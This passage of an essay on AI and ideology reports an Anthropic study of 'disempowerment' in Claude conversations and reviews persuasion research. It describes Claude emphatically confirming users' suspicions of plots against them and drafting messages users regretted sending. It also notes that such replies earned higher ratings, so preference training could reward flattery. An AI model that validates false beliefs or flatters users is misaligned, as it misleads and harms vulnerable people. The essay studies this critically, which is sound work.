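They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when she doesn't rank them that way. Or she might ask it to write a public comment, and it might write one that doesn't express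 what she thinks.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Someone who asks Claude to decide who was right in every quarrel with her husband creates this potential, even if she would have come to the same conclusions herself. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

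Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

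The falsehoods usually came from users rather than Claude. Users described a suspicion, such as that relatives or officials were plotting against them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. They then built on the confirmation and asked for more. Other users asked whether a partner was "toxic", or asked for the exact words to send. Some sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

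In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only when people had acted in ways they regretted. So people's satisfaction with a chatbot is poor evidence that it hasn't misled them.

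The ratings also suggest that a company could unintentionally make the problem worse, because developers train chatbots partly on what people prefer and could end up rewarding flattery. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to judge replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that it neither strongly encouraged disempowering replies nor reliably discouraged them.

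The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether it rose because Claude changed, its users changed, or different users left ratings.

Anthropic has an interest in low figures, outsiders can't read the conversations, and Anthropic's own models did the grading. But the paper includes a good deal that is unflattering to the company, and the researchers published their instructions to the grading models so that others could repeat the analysis elsewhere. More than 95 per cent of the models' grades were within one level of human grades. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model could grade every severe case as moderate and still pass. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so the study can't show how a person changes over months of use.

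Dahl's definition is hard to apply to these conversations. Users usually asked for the judgments, advice and writing that Claude gave them, and presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted a user to leave her husband. Foucault's question about whom people treat as an authority fits better. Some users called Claude a mentor and a few called it "Master", though this was much rarer than signs that a user was in distress.

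Theories of ideology don't fit the worst cases very well either. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him, or that he is a prophet, has a false belief that could ruin his life but does little to keep a social order going.

The definition of disempowerment also raises the problem of real interests again. Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their values for themselves, and they treat regret as a sign that something went wrong. This resembles Lukes's proposal in 1974 to ask what people would choose when relatively free of another's power. Suppose a call-centre worker asks Claude how to raise her score, gets accurate advice, follows it and is pleased with the result. Her beliefs are true and she acts on values she recognises as her own, so the grading would probably find no disempowerment. Haslanger would still ask how the score came to matter so much to her.

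### What a test of ideology would need

A shift of a few points on one issue shows that AI can influence belief, but a theory of ideology is a much broader claim, and a study testing it would need to look for at least four more things.

The change would have to last, or something in people's lives would have to keep renewing it. The longest follow-up so far found that little of the change remained after five to ten months, though the experiments did not test the effect of regular conversations on the same issue.

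The change would also have to reach many of a person's beliefs. The 2025 persuasion experiments covered 707 issues, but each conversation was about only one of them. They show that AI can move people on almost any subject, but they didn't test whether it can give someone a new outlook. To test that, researchers would need to have a chatbot discuss one issue with people and then ask them about others. If a chatbot persuaded workers that scoring is fair, and they also became more hostile to unions and less willing to tax the rich, their outlook would seem to have changed.

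Many theories of ideology are about what people can imagine as well as what they approve of. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying this. It is an ethnography of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, based on diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices between April and June 2025. Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable and widened the range of futures open to them. A woman in Singapore said AI had taught her to write and speak better at work, so that senior male colleagues respected her, and she credited it with her higher pay.

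Far fewer felt better able to change the systems they lived in. An actor in Germany described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society and said she could not stop it. Someone who distrusts technology companies might see a pattern in which AI encourages people to improve themselves but leaves them resigned about everything else. The woman in Singapore, for instance, learned to speak in a way her colleagues already respected, rather than getting them to respect how she had spoken before.

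But the study can't establish that AI had this effect, because it had no comparison group, and people who never use chatbots may feel just as powerless. The actor may also be right that she can't stop it. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells AI, though they warn that feeling more capable may not mean having more power.

Finally, for AI's influence to count as ideology in the critical sense, somebody would have to benefit, and the arrangement that benefits them would have to be unjust. Save the Children gained from the donation experiment, but few people would call a charity appeal ideology in this sense. The other persuasion experiments used opinions from both sides of politics, or let the debaters choose, so they were not designed to show that any group gained.

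| Study | Does the change last? | Does it reach many of a person's beliefs? | Does it affect what people think possible? | Does someone benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Partly, after one month | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Slightly, after 5–10 months | Not tested | Not tested | A charity, briefly |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Not tested | Only views on social media | Not tested | Not tested |
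| Agarwal and colleagues | Not tested | Writing style, not beliefs | Not tested | Americans gained more efficiency |
| Qiu and colleagues | Lower diversity persisted | Possibly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not tested | In some severe cases | Not tested | Not tested |
| Beacock and colleagues | By users' own account | By users' own account | By users' own account | Users felt that they did |

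No study in the table meets all four conditions, and the experiments with the best controls meet the fewest. This is partly because paying someone for a 14-minute conversation costs much less than following them for a year.

A company with many call centres could run a better test. It could score every worker the same way and give a randomly chosen half of the centres a chatbot that coaches workers on their scores. The company should not instruct the chatbot to favour or oppose scoring, because a defender of the task-based view could then attribute the result to ordinary persuasion. After a year, researchers would switch the chatbot off for a month, then ask workers at all the centres whether low scorers deserve less pay, whether they would vote to share the bonus equally, and whether they could imagine a call centre without scores. They would also compare wages, resignations and profits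 to see who had gained.

If the coached workers had become more attached to the scoring and the company was paying them less for the same work, critics of ideology would have the kind of evidence they have lacked. If the two groups gave the same answers, the chatbot had probably made little difference. Even then, both groups would have grown up with school marks and star ratings, and the experiment couldn't show how those had affected them.
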